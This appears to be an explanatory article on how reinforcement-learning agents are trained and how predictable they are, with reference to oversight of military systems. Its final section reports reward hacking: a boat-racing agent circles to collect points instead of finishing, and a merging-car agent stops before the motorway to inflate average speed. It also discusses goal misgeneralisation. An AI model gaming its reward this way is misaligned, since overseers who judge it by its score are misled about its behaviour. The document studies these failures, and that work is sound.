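# Predictability and human oversight of reinforcement-learning agents, from training to military use

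## How does learning from reward differ from learning from examples?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to obtain more reward from an environment. The environment may be a board game, a simulated aircraft or a stream of questions from users. The reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. Supervised learning, the more widely used branch, trains a model to reproduce the correct answers given with a set of examples. Engineers have applied RL to backgammon, Go, robot control and driving, and it is now a regular stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

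People who label a dataset specify the behaviour they want, whereas people who design a reward specify how to score behaviour. The training process then searches for behaviour that scores well. Because of this search, the people responsible for an RL agent can find it hard to foresee what it will do, whether it plays a game or steers a drone.

### The two objectives

A supervised learner receives pairs, each made up of an input $x$ (say, an X-ray image) and a label $y$ (the diagnosis). The model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and from them it computes a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for every possible label. A loss function measures how far the model is from the labels. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the dataset $D$:

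$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

A model that gives the correct label a probability of 1 has a loss of zero on that example. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. Training changes $\theta$ in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

In RL the agent finds itself at each step in a state, such as a position on a board or a set of sensor readings. It takes an action, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state. The rule that gives the probability of each action in each state is the agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The sum of the rewards over time is the return, and designers usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the average return as large as possible:

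$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, one whole run of states, actions and rewards. The loss is an average over $D$, a dataset that somebody collected, whereas the return is an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. Changing $\theta$ therefore changes the data as well as the score.

### One update, worked by hand

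Suppose a model chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes the probabilities by changing the logits.

In the supervised case, a label marks action 2 as correct. The gradient of the log-probability, which gives the direction of the update, is the target minus the prediction: (0, 1, 0) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). The logit of action 2 rises and the other two fall. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15.

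In learning from reward, the model has no label. In this example, it draws action 1 at random from its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, calculates the update as if the sampled action were the label, then multiplies it by the reward: 1 × [(1, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)] = (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). Adding this to the logits moves the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. If the reward had been 0, the update would have been zero for all three logits and the model would not have changed.

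Action 1 is now more likely, although the update contains no information about what action 2 would have earned. RL strengthens whichever action the agent happened to try. Most practical methods reduce this effect by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.5, a reward of 0 for action 1 changes the logits in proportion to (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10). Action 1 becomes less likely, and the logits of the other two actions rise in proportion to their existing probabilities, again without any evidence about either.

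If action 2 earns a reward of 1 and the other actions earn 0, the average update over many draws, without a baseline, is 0.3 × (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), or (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06). This is in the same direction as the update from the label but three tenths the size, because the model has a 0.3 probability of trying the right action. If that probability were one in a million, the average update would be a millionth the size of the label's, and a training run might end before the model had drawn the right action once.

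Engineers who train language models often meet this problem. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. When the answers are all wrong or all right, each one's reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of RL runs on one or a few graphics processors, covers both this failure and the "cold start", in which the reward never leaves zero. For a cold start, Verma recommends beginning with supervised training, and giving partial credit if the reward still stays at zero.

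### What changes when the feedback is a score

Textbooks call a label instructive feedback and a reward evaluative feedback. A label is the same whatever the learner did, whereas a reward depends on the action taken and does not show whether a better one was available. An agent that scores 0.7 cannot tell from that number whether it could have scored 0.9. Rewards let designers train for results they can recognise but do not know how to produce, such as a program that passes a hard set of tests. They also introduce the risk of reward hacking, in which the agent obtains high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

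The agent's choices also determine its training data. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by where this data comes from. It uses "off-policy" for learning from trajectories produced elsewhere, such as human demonstrations, another model's answers or stored runs of an earlier version, and "on-policy" for learning from trajectories freshly sampled from the current policy. A team can read through a labelled dataset before training begins, but an on-policy agent's data does not exist until the agent acts, and it changes with every update.

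*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that helps separate the effect of the reward in RL from the effect of fresh data. The researchers sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, kept those that were correct and under 3,500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. One version drew new answers from the current policy throughout training, while another learned from a fixed batch built with the same filter and the same number of questions. From the difference on a set of mathematics problems, the researchers conclude that fresh data mattered more than elaborate objectives or reward formulas. This conclusion is limited because the filter itself acts as a reward, since keeping the correct answers and discarding the rest is the same as giving a reward of 1 or 0 without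 a baseline, as in the worked update above. But the experiment does suggest that the source of the data deserves as much attention as the formula.

Learning from reward also involves delayed consequences. An error on one X-ray does not affect which X-ray comes next, but a chess move changes every later position, and the reward may arrive forty moves afterwards. The learner has to work out which moves deserve the credit. A language model that solves a mathematics problem may write thousands of tokens and receive one score for the final answer. The plain policy-gradient rule multiplies the update for every token by that score, so when a solution ends well, training reinforces any wrong steps along with the good ones. Two common remedies are a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state so that a step gets credit only for improving on the estimate, and process rewards,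 which score the intermediate steps. The designer also chooses a discount factor, $\gamma$, which sets how far ahead training takes consequences into account. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward at the fiftieth step counts for about half a per cent of its full value; at 0.99, it counts for 61 per cent.

Finally, the agent must explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out whether they are. In the three-action example, suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 1 and action 2 always gives a reward of 2. If the model draws action 1 twice in a row, then without a baseline the probability of action 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.13, and the better action becomes steadily harder to discover. One simple safeguard is to have the agent pick at random in a small fraction of cases. A policy that samples its actions explores without this safeguard as long as its probabilities stay spread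 out, and engineers measure that spread as entropy. The spread can vanish quickly. Verma reports a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 of training. The need to explore is also why so much RL takes place in simulators, where a bad experiment wastes only computing time.

Researchers disagree about how far exploration takes a language model beyond what it could already do. Verma titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", which fits the arithmetic above, since the push toward an answer shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Yet in the same book, Verma credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with showing that reward alone can make reasoning grow. Zhao and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that on-policy RL often improves behaviour on the states the model already visits, and that stronger guidance can help the model reach solutions it almost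 never found before. Verma's runs used small models and little hardware, so they are weak evidence about what the largest laboratories can achieve with RL.

### Copying a demonstrator

Behaviour cloning applies supervised learning to sequential tasks like those in RL, where a model must choose an action in each state and its actions affect the states that follow. A demonstrator drives a car or flies an aircraft while a recorder stores each situation, labelled with the action the demonstrator took. The model learns to reproduce those actions, without reward or exploration. An early example is Dean Pomerleau's work around 1991 on neural networks that learned to steer a vehicle by copying a human driver.

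Learning from examples does not require designers to write a reward, and it lets them inspect the training data. The model's skill is limited to roughly that of the demonstrator. Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, small errors can also lead the model into situations the demonstrator never met, where further errors accumulate.

A model trained on examples can look very much like an RL agent from outside. Both take in a state and put out an action, and both may use the same kind of neural network. An observer who watches a drone avoid a tree cannot tell whether its controller learned by copying a pilot or by earning rewards in a simulator, and would have to check the training record to find out.

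### How language models combine the two

The terms "state" and "action" apply fairly naturally to a language model. Zhao and colleagues treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, which makes a complete answer a trajectory. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same setup. The model is therefore a policy from the beginning, and the stages of its training differ in what feedback it gets and whose text that feedback applies to.

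Pre-training comes first and takes in by far the most text. The model learns to predict each token in a large body of writing from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of the log-probabilities of the actual next tokens, which is the supervised loss above with its sign reversed. Nobody has to write labels, because the text supplies them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a Chinese model family, reports using more than 32 trillion tokens for this stage.

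*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a model that has only been pre-trained completes text and does not follow instructions. For example, it may continue a question with three more questions. To teach it to follow instructions, developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. This stage uses no reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations, while *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning and behaviour cloning closely related.

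RL usually follows. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. The language model then trains by RL on the reward model's scores. Because the reward model is trained by supervised learning, errors in the rankings, or in what it learned from them, pass into the policy.

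RLHF suits qualities that no mechanical test can measure. For that reason, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a model with an openly published training recipe, uses it for open-ended quality. A reward can also harm skills it was not meant to affect. When *Rufus-Air* was trained on an unfiltered set of conversation prompts, its other abilities got worse, most visibly coding.

Developers do not need a reward model when a program can check the answer, for example by running a unit test or comparing the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known solution. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) argues for this method. Every prompt in that model's RL data could be checked automatically and unambiguously, so the developers did not have to train a reward model whose noise could overwhelm the learning signal.

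Many developers use both forms of learning. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by four stages of RL. The first three stages consisted almost entirely of checkable mathematics, puzzles and code, and the last was a short phase of RLHF aimed at chat. The largest American laboratories describe their models in similar terms, with less detail. OpenAI says in its documentation for GPT-5.5 that it uses RL to train its reasoning models to reason. It also names RL, alongside pre-training and alignment work, as the basis of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. Anthropic describes "substantial post-training" (training after pre-training) for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during RL.

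DeepSeek-V4 blurs the line between learning from reward and learning from examples. For tasks that are hard to check, its developers replaced the usual reward model with the language model, which graded answers against written rubrics, and used RL to improve its grading and answering together. They report that this needed only a small set of human annotations. They also used fine-tuning and RL to produce more than ten specialist models, for mathematics, programming and other fields, and then merged them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a single student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would assign at each token. The student produces its own data, as in RL, but receives a target at each token, as in supervised learning. Distillation replaced the final round of mixed RL used in the earlier recipe, so the finished model learns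 behaviour from specialists that were themselves shaped by reward.

The table sorts these methods by the source of the data and the kind of feedback. It includes offline preference tuning, which trains a model directly on stored comparisons between responses, without sampling new responses.

| Source of the data | Feedback supplies a target to match | Feedback scores or ranks what was done |
|---|---|---|
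| People, other models or stored text | Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, behaviour cloning | Offline preference tuning |
| The model's current policy | On-policy distillation | RLHF, RL with verifiable rewards |

### Trained on reward, still learning, acting alone

A system can be trained on reward, keep learning after deployment, or act without an operator. These three properties have little to do with one another, but public discussion often conflates them. A chess program may owe all its skill to RL, never change after release, and only suggest moves to a human player. A spam filter that retrains every night on the messages its users mark as junk keeps learning after deployment, but entirely from labels. A thermostat and a drone that follows hand-written rules along a fixed route both act without an operator, though neither has ever learned anything.

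Developers can train a policy by RL and then freeze it by stopping the updates and installing a fixed copy of the parameters. The reward then has no further effect, and the system may not even compute one. A frozen policy's behaviour still varies, because the policy responds differently to different states and may draw its actions at random. It can also encounter states that never came up in training.

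A language model's state includes the text so far, so a change in state is easy to mistake for learning. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that keeps its entire reasoning history from turn to turn in conversations where it uses software tools, within a window of up to a million tokens. If such a model gets an error message and changes its approach, it looks as though it has learned something, but only its state has changed, not its parameters. The change does not carry over to a new conversation without that history.

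Experience from use can still reach a model more slowly, through later training. OpenAI lists information that users provide among the training data for GPT-5.5, so one version's users can help shape the next, but only after a new round of training and a decision to release. A continually learning system updates its parameters while in service, without that interval, so the results of a test on Monday may no longer apply to its policy on Friday. If the system learns by RL, it also has to keep exploring, so it will sometimes take actions around real people and equipment that are inferior by its own estimates.

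## What does it mean to predict a trained agent, and does reward make it harder?

Predicting an agent can mean forecasting its next action, the result of its actions, or when it will fail. People can often do one of these without the others. A club player facing a strong chess program can be nearly certain of losing, based on the program's record against people, but cannot tell where it will move next. A player who could predict every move could play as well as the program by choosing the same moves.

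Predicting an agent's failures requires knowing which situations cause them. Suppose a program has won 990 of its last 1,000 games. Against similar opponents it will probably fail about once in a hundred games, but the record does not show which positions cause trouble. An opponent who discovers such a position can aim for it every time, and the program may then lose far more often. Even 300 independent trials without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 per cent.

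Predicting what a trained agent will do in use requires predicting its surroundings as well as knowing its policy. If the policy is frozen, an engineer with a copy of it can enter a state and read off the probability of each action. But the state the agent will be in depends on the weather, on other people and on what the agent has already done.

### Predictability and reliability

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), grew out of a June 2018 meeting with independent experts on robotics and AI about human control of weapons. The paper defines reliability as how consistently a system functions as intended, without failures or unintended effects. It defines predictability broadly as knowing what outcome will follow from activating the system in particular circumstances, and narrowly as knowing how the system carries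 out its task.

The ICRC's main example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine may go off every time something heavy enough presses on it, which makes it reliable and, in the narrow sense, predictable. Its effects are still unpredictable because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The chess program is the opposite, since people can foresee the outcome even though its choice of moves is obscure. The mine has no learned behaviour, so replacing a learned policy with simple rules does not by itself make the consequences foreseeable.

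According to the ICRC, much of the difficulty in predicting a system comes from its environment, how it interacts with that environment and the complexity of its task. An aircraft autopilot is easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because airspace is simpler than a street. The ICRC therefore suggests limiting a system's task, the area it operates in and how long it operates alone. It doubts that testing can replace these limits. Testers cannot try every input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have seen, and a simulation is useful only if its builders already know which situations are critical.

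The ICRC is blunter about RL, calling the way an RL algorithm will learn and then perform its task "entirely unpredictable". It compares this to a drop of water landing on top of an unknown mountain. An observer can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not which route it will take or when it will arrive. The comparison supports a weaker claim than "entirely unpredictable", because the observer can still foresee the outcome. The ICRC also applies the phrase to both training and use, although engineers can test a policy once it is trained and frozen, before they deploy it.

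In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) writes that military AI should do what people expect and should do so for intelligible reasons. He calls these requirements predictability and understandability, and asks how much of each a particular use demands and how anyone could assure it. A system can have one without the other. For example, testers might establish that a neural network stops for pedestrians in 9,999 of 10,000 trials without being able to explain why. Understanding becomes more valuable when conditions change. A person who knows why a system behaves as it does can work out whether the reasons still apply in fog, whereas a test record from clear days gives little guidance.

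### One recipe, many policies

Two RL training runs with identical settings but different random seeds can produce quite different agents, unlike the water drops, which are all assumed to end in the same lake. A random seed is a number, set at the start of each run, that fixes all the "random" choices the software will make, including the network's initial parameters and the actions it samples.

The three-action model from the previous section shows how a seed can affect training. Action 1 again earns a reward of 1 and action 2 a reward of 2. The probability of the better action starts at 0.3, then falls to 0.18 if the first draw is action 1 or rises to 0.79 if it is action 2. The two models will then collect different data, so their next updates will also differ. A seed also affects supervised training, but there both runs learn from the same dataset.

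Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured this effect on HalfCheetah, a standard test in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. They trained it ten times with TRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and changed only the seed. Then they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The averages differed so much that a reader might have taken them for two different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will differ more than others, so the result shows that a misleading comparison can happen but not how often it would.

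The same researchers found that choices papers seldom discussed had large effects. With the same small network, three published implementations of TRPO reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. When they gave another method, PPO, a larger policy network and changed nothing else, its average return fell from 2,201 to −1,180. Other combinations were much steadier. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, the 95 per cent confidence interval for TRPO's average return was 2,854 to 3,076, compared with 607 to 2,370 for a method called DDPG. The spread between runs depends on the combination of method and task, so engineers have to measure it for each one.

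*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five random seeds or fewer, and recommends running more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later improvement by Agarwal and colleagues, the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. The survey says that several well-known advances on a set of Atari games vanished or reversed once Agarwal's group allowed for statistical uncertainty. However, the survey is a second-hand source, and it misreports which algorithms Henderson's group tested. The interquartile mean is better suited to comparing algorithms than to assessing safety, where the worst quarter of the runs may matter most.

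Variation between training runs limits what people can forecast before training, but it matters less for predicting a policy they already have. *Let's Play Again* (2019) separately studies how much a single trained agent's performance varies, which its authors believed nobody had examined for deep RL. A team that has trained one policy and tested it thoroughly need not care that another seed would have produced a worse one. But if the team retrains the policy, perhaps to add a sensor or fix a fault, it cannot assume that the old test results still hold, even if the training setup is almost unchanged.

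### Strategies nobody specified

An agent may also reach a foreseeable result in a way that surprises its designers. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues studied this at OpenAI with a simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders received +1 if they were all out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the arena, so agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

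At first, hiders only ran away and seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. About 75 million games later, seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb in. Within another 10 million games, hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move.

The researchers had expected the progression to end at this point. But at around 380 million games, seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the arena to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so a seeker could move the box while holding it and standing on top. Hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

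Baker and colleagues could have predicted from the start that seekers would get better at finding hiders, but they did not predict the method, box surfing, which depended on a detail of their own simulator. The usual measurements would not have helped much. Box surfing showed up as only a slight increase in box movement, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend themselves by locking the boxes, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock them all. The researchers describe reward as an insufficient measure of progress in games like this, since it can leave unclear whether both sides are improving or neither is. People who supervised such a system by its score alone could miss a major change in its behaviour.

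Strategies that nobody foresaw can still appear consistently across training runs. The researchers plotted three independent runs that passed through the same six stages, and they call the progression fairly robust as long as the arena varies from game to game. With less variation, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes just carried boxes as movable shields. A team that repeated the experiment today could therefore forecast box surfing with some confidence. Running the full training process in simulation is one way to predict what an RL agent will learn, but it reveals only behavior that the simulator allows and may take hundreds of millions of games.

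### Several agents learning together

Hide-and-seek also shows why several learning agents are harder to predict than one. Each agent is part of the other's environment, so when one side learns, the other side's task changes. In a much simpler game, a hider goes left or right and a seeker searches one side. If the seeker searches left 60 per cent of the time, the hider does best by always going right, where the seeker finds it in 40 per cent of games. Once the seeker learns this habit and always searches right, it finds the hider every time, even though the hider's policy has not changed. A test result for such a policy therefore holds only for the opponents in the test.

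The ICRC believes interaction between RL systems worsens every other difficulty it lists. It has similar concerns about swarms of robots, whose combined behaviour may be unlike anything a single robot does. Freezing the policies removes only part of the problem, because the robots can still respond in many combinations. If each of five robots has ten typical ways of responding, the group has 100,000 combinations, and a team that tests each robot alone will have seen none of them. The hide-and-seek results suggest that designers can discover some of these effects by training and testing agents in groups, but designers cannot do this with an adversary's systems because they do not have them.

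### Is copying a demonstrator more predictable?

There is a good case for training on examples rather than reward when a predictable system is needed for a single decision, such as labelling an X-ray. The examples show what the developers want, and if new X-rays resemble the test set, an error rate of 1 per cent in testing should remain about 1 per cent in use. Behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to copy example actions, gives no such assurance, because the agent's mistakes affect what it sees next.

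Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction $e$ of the situations that the demonstrator meets, and that a bad step costs at most 1. If errors did not accumulate, the policy would lose about $eT$ over $T$ steps. In the worst case, the extra loss grows with the square of the length of the task:

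$$\text{loss of the clone} \le \text{loss of the demonstrator} + e\,T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and a task of 100 steps, $eT$ is 1 and $eT^2$ is 100, the largest loss possible. A policy with 99 per cent accuracy makes one mistake per run on average, and it can lose every step if that mistake always comes at the first step and the policy never gets back to a situation covered in its training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a second paper from the same year, confirms that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks reach it. It also cites a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. The table compares these cases with a simple one in which mistakes are equally likely at every step but permanent.

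| What happens after a mistake, with $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The policy recovers at once | 1 |
| The wrong output becomes the next input (Kääriäinen's example) | About 29 |
| The policy never recovers, and mistakes are spread evenly over the run | About 37 |
| The policy never recovers, and the mistake always comes at the first step | 100 |

A driver who drifts a few centimetres and steers back is near the top of the table, and one who goes off a cliff is near the bottom. Every row has the same accuracy figure, so a buyer cannot use it to tell which kind of system is being offered.

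Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The cloned policy acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action it should have taken, and the developers add these examples to the dataset and retrain the policy. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The expected loss then grows in proportion to $T$, if the demonstrator could recover from such a mistake within a few steps. If even the demonstrator could not recover, the guarantee may be no better than before. The method worked on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., but it requires a demonstrator who is available throughout training and a safe place for a half-trained policy to make mistakes. An on-policy RL agent already experiences its own mistakes during training.

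Later theory is more favorable to plain cloning. Under the older analysis, a task ten times as long could require a hundred times as many demonstrations to keep the total loss at the same level. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that ten times as many can suffice if the model trains on the logarithmic loss described in the previous section. When the total reward stays fixed however long the task is, as with a single point for success at the end, the number of demonstrations need not grow with the task's length at all.

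Their proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps. It considers the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run. Until the first disagreement, both have followed the same path, so it makes no difference whether one counts disagreements along the clone's path or along the demonstrator's. The step that caused the trouble in the older argument, moving from the demonstrator's situations to the clone's, therefore adds no extra loss. Training on the logarithmic loss keeps this whole-run probability low, and the loss can be no greater than the total reward at stake multiplied by that probability. If $R$ is the largest total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$:

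$$\text{loss relative to the demonstrator} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Ross and Bagnell's result still holds, and the table still applies to a policy already known to err in 1 per cent of situations. Foster and colleagues change the estimate of how much data it takes to make such errors rare. They also tested the prediction on a simulated walker and an Atari game, cloning demonstrators trained by RL, and found that performance stayed level or improved slightly as the tasks got longer. Results for text generation were broadly similar but less clear.

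The proof relies on conditions that real demonstrations may not meet. It assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator's choices vary, the required number of demonstrations can again grow with the square of the length. The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as most modern networks do, and be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. A human driver breaks at least two of these conditions by reacting differently on different days and noticing things that the car's cameras miss. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. It treats the difference between the situations the demonstrator encounters and those the learner encounters as a continuing weakness of training on recordings alone. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners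 have often seen cloned policies become unstable, and say that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

### Fine-tuning by reward and by example

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two kinds of training more directly in language models. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers trained models on an arithmetic card game called GeneralPoints and a visual navigation task called V-IRL, then tested them with changed rules or unfamiliar images. Models trained with RL handled the changes, while models trained only to imitate examples tended to keep applying the rules they had seen in training. Rewarding correct final answers also improved how well the models recognised what was in an image.

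The study's design limits what we can conclude about RL by itself. The RL runs started from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers found was still necessary to stabilize the output format. The study therefore compares training on examples alone with training on examples and then with reward. Both tasks also have answers that a program can check, which gives RL an unusually clean signal.

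The quality of the examples matters too. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL usually generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, but points to evidence that relatively small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after RL. It proposes filtering the training examples so that supervised fine-tuning catches up. If better data can close the gap, reward itself is not the source of RL's advantage. The experiment on on-policy data in the previous section also suggested this.

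Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets less of what it could already do when it learns by online, or on-policy, RL than by supervised fine-tuning. The three-action model suggests one reason. Suppose that actions 1 and 2 are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while action 3 earns 0. The average RL update to the three logits is (0.10, 0.06, −0.16), which raises the logits of both correct actions. A label that names action 2 gives the same supervised update as before, (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), which sharply lowers the logit of action 1 even though that action is also correct. Many small changes like this could erode behaviour unrelated to the new task. RL's advantage would shrink if the labelled examples came from the model's own correct answers.

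Training that changes a model less makes it easier to predict, because more of the earlier test results will still apply afterwards. Better generalisation is less clearly helpful, because an agent can remain skilled in new conditions while pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and a score on changed card-game rules would not reveal it.

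## What happens when the reward measures the wrong thing?

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward suits the training conditions. In reward hacking, the reward is faulty, so the agent's score rises as it learns the unwanted behaviour during training.

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers expected an agent trained on this score to finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

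A short sum shows why circling can win. Suppose that finishing earns 10 points, circling earns one point every two steps for ever, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. The points from circling are then worth

$$0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + 0.99^6 + \dots = \frac{0.9801}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 49$$

Circling is better even if the finish line is directly in front of the boat. If the line is 100 steps away, the prize would have to exceed about 135 points for finishing to be better, because the discount reduces it to 37 per cent. If the discount factor were 0.9 instead, circling would be worth only about 4 points, and a boat close to the line would finish. The outcome depends on numbers that designers often choose for other reasons, such as making training stable.

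DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards the goal that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, designers assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and give the agent a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an endless run, these rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the agent gains nothing from them by circling. Potential-based rewards preserve only the ranking of policies under the main reward, so the designers still have to get that reward right.

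### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make the true result worse. They call the two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

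$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is the average return, as before. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, the proxy never ranks one plan above another that the owner prefers, though it rates some plans as equal that the owner does not.

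Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 from the proxy, and the owner also values it at 1. A policy that cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time earns 0.9 from the proxy, but the owner values it at 1.9.

The paper's main theorem generalises this result to any set of policies that includes every small adjustment to the action probabilities of some policy in the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies will raise one return and lower the other. Considering only policies that score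 close to the maximum does not help, because small adjustments remain possible. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem proves only that a harmful switch exists somewhere in the set. Skalse and colleagues stress that training may never find it, so the theorem does not show that reward hacking is unavoidable, though people sometimes read it that way. The definition also ignores the size of the harm and counts cases that would worry nobody, such as a dishwashing agent that could have solved climate change but scored badly on the dishes. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that do not depend on history.

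*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises this definition as too restrictive. It calls a reward a proxy only if that reward correlates with the true reward under some reference behaviour, such as that of an existing policy. Hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the reference behaviour does. This definition better captures the complaint that the boat raced worse than an ordinary player.

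### Capability and over-optimisation

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested how often optimisation does harm by training agents of varying capability on flawed rewards they had written for simulated tasks. The agents were much weaker than today's systems. Skalse and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred in five of the nine settings.

In one of Pan's tasks, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, but the designers wanted short journeys. Agents with small networks joined the traffic, while agents with larger networks stopped before the motorway and stayed there. For example, if merging slows all ten cars to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80. If one car waits and the other nine drive at 100, the average rises to 90, but the waiting car never arrives.

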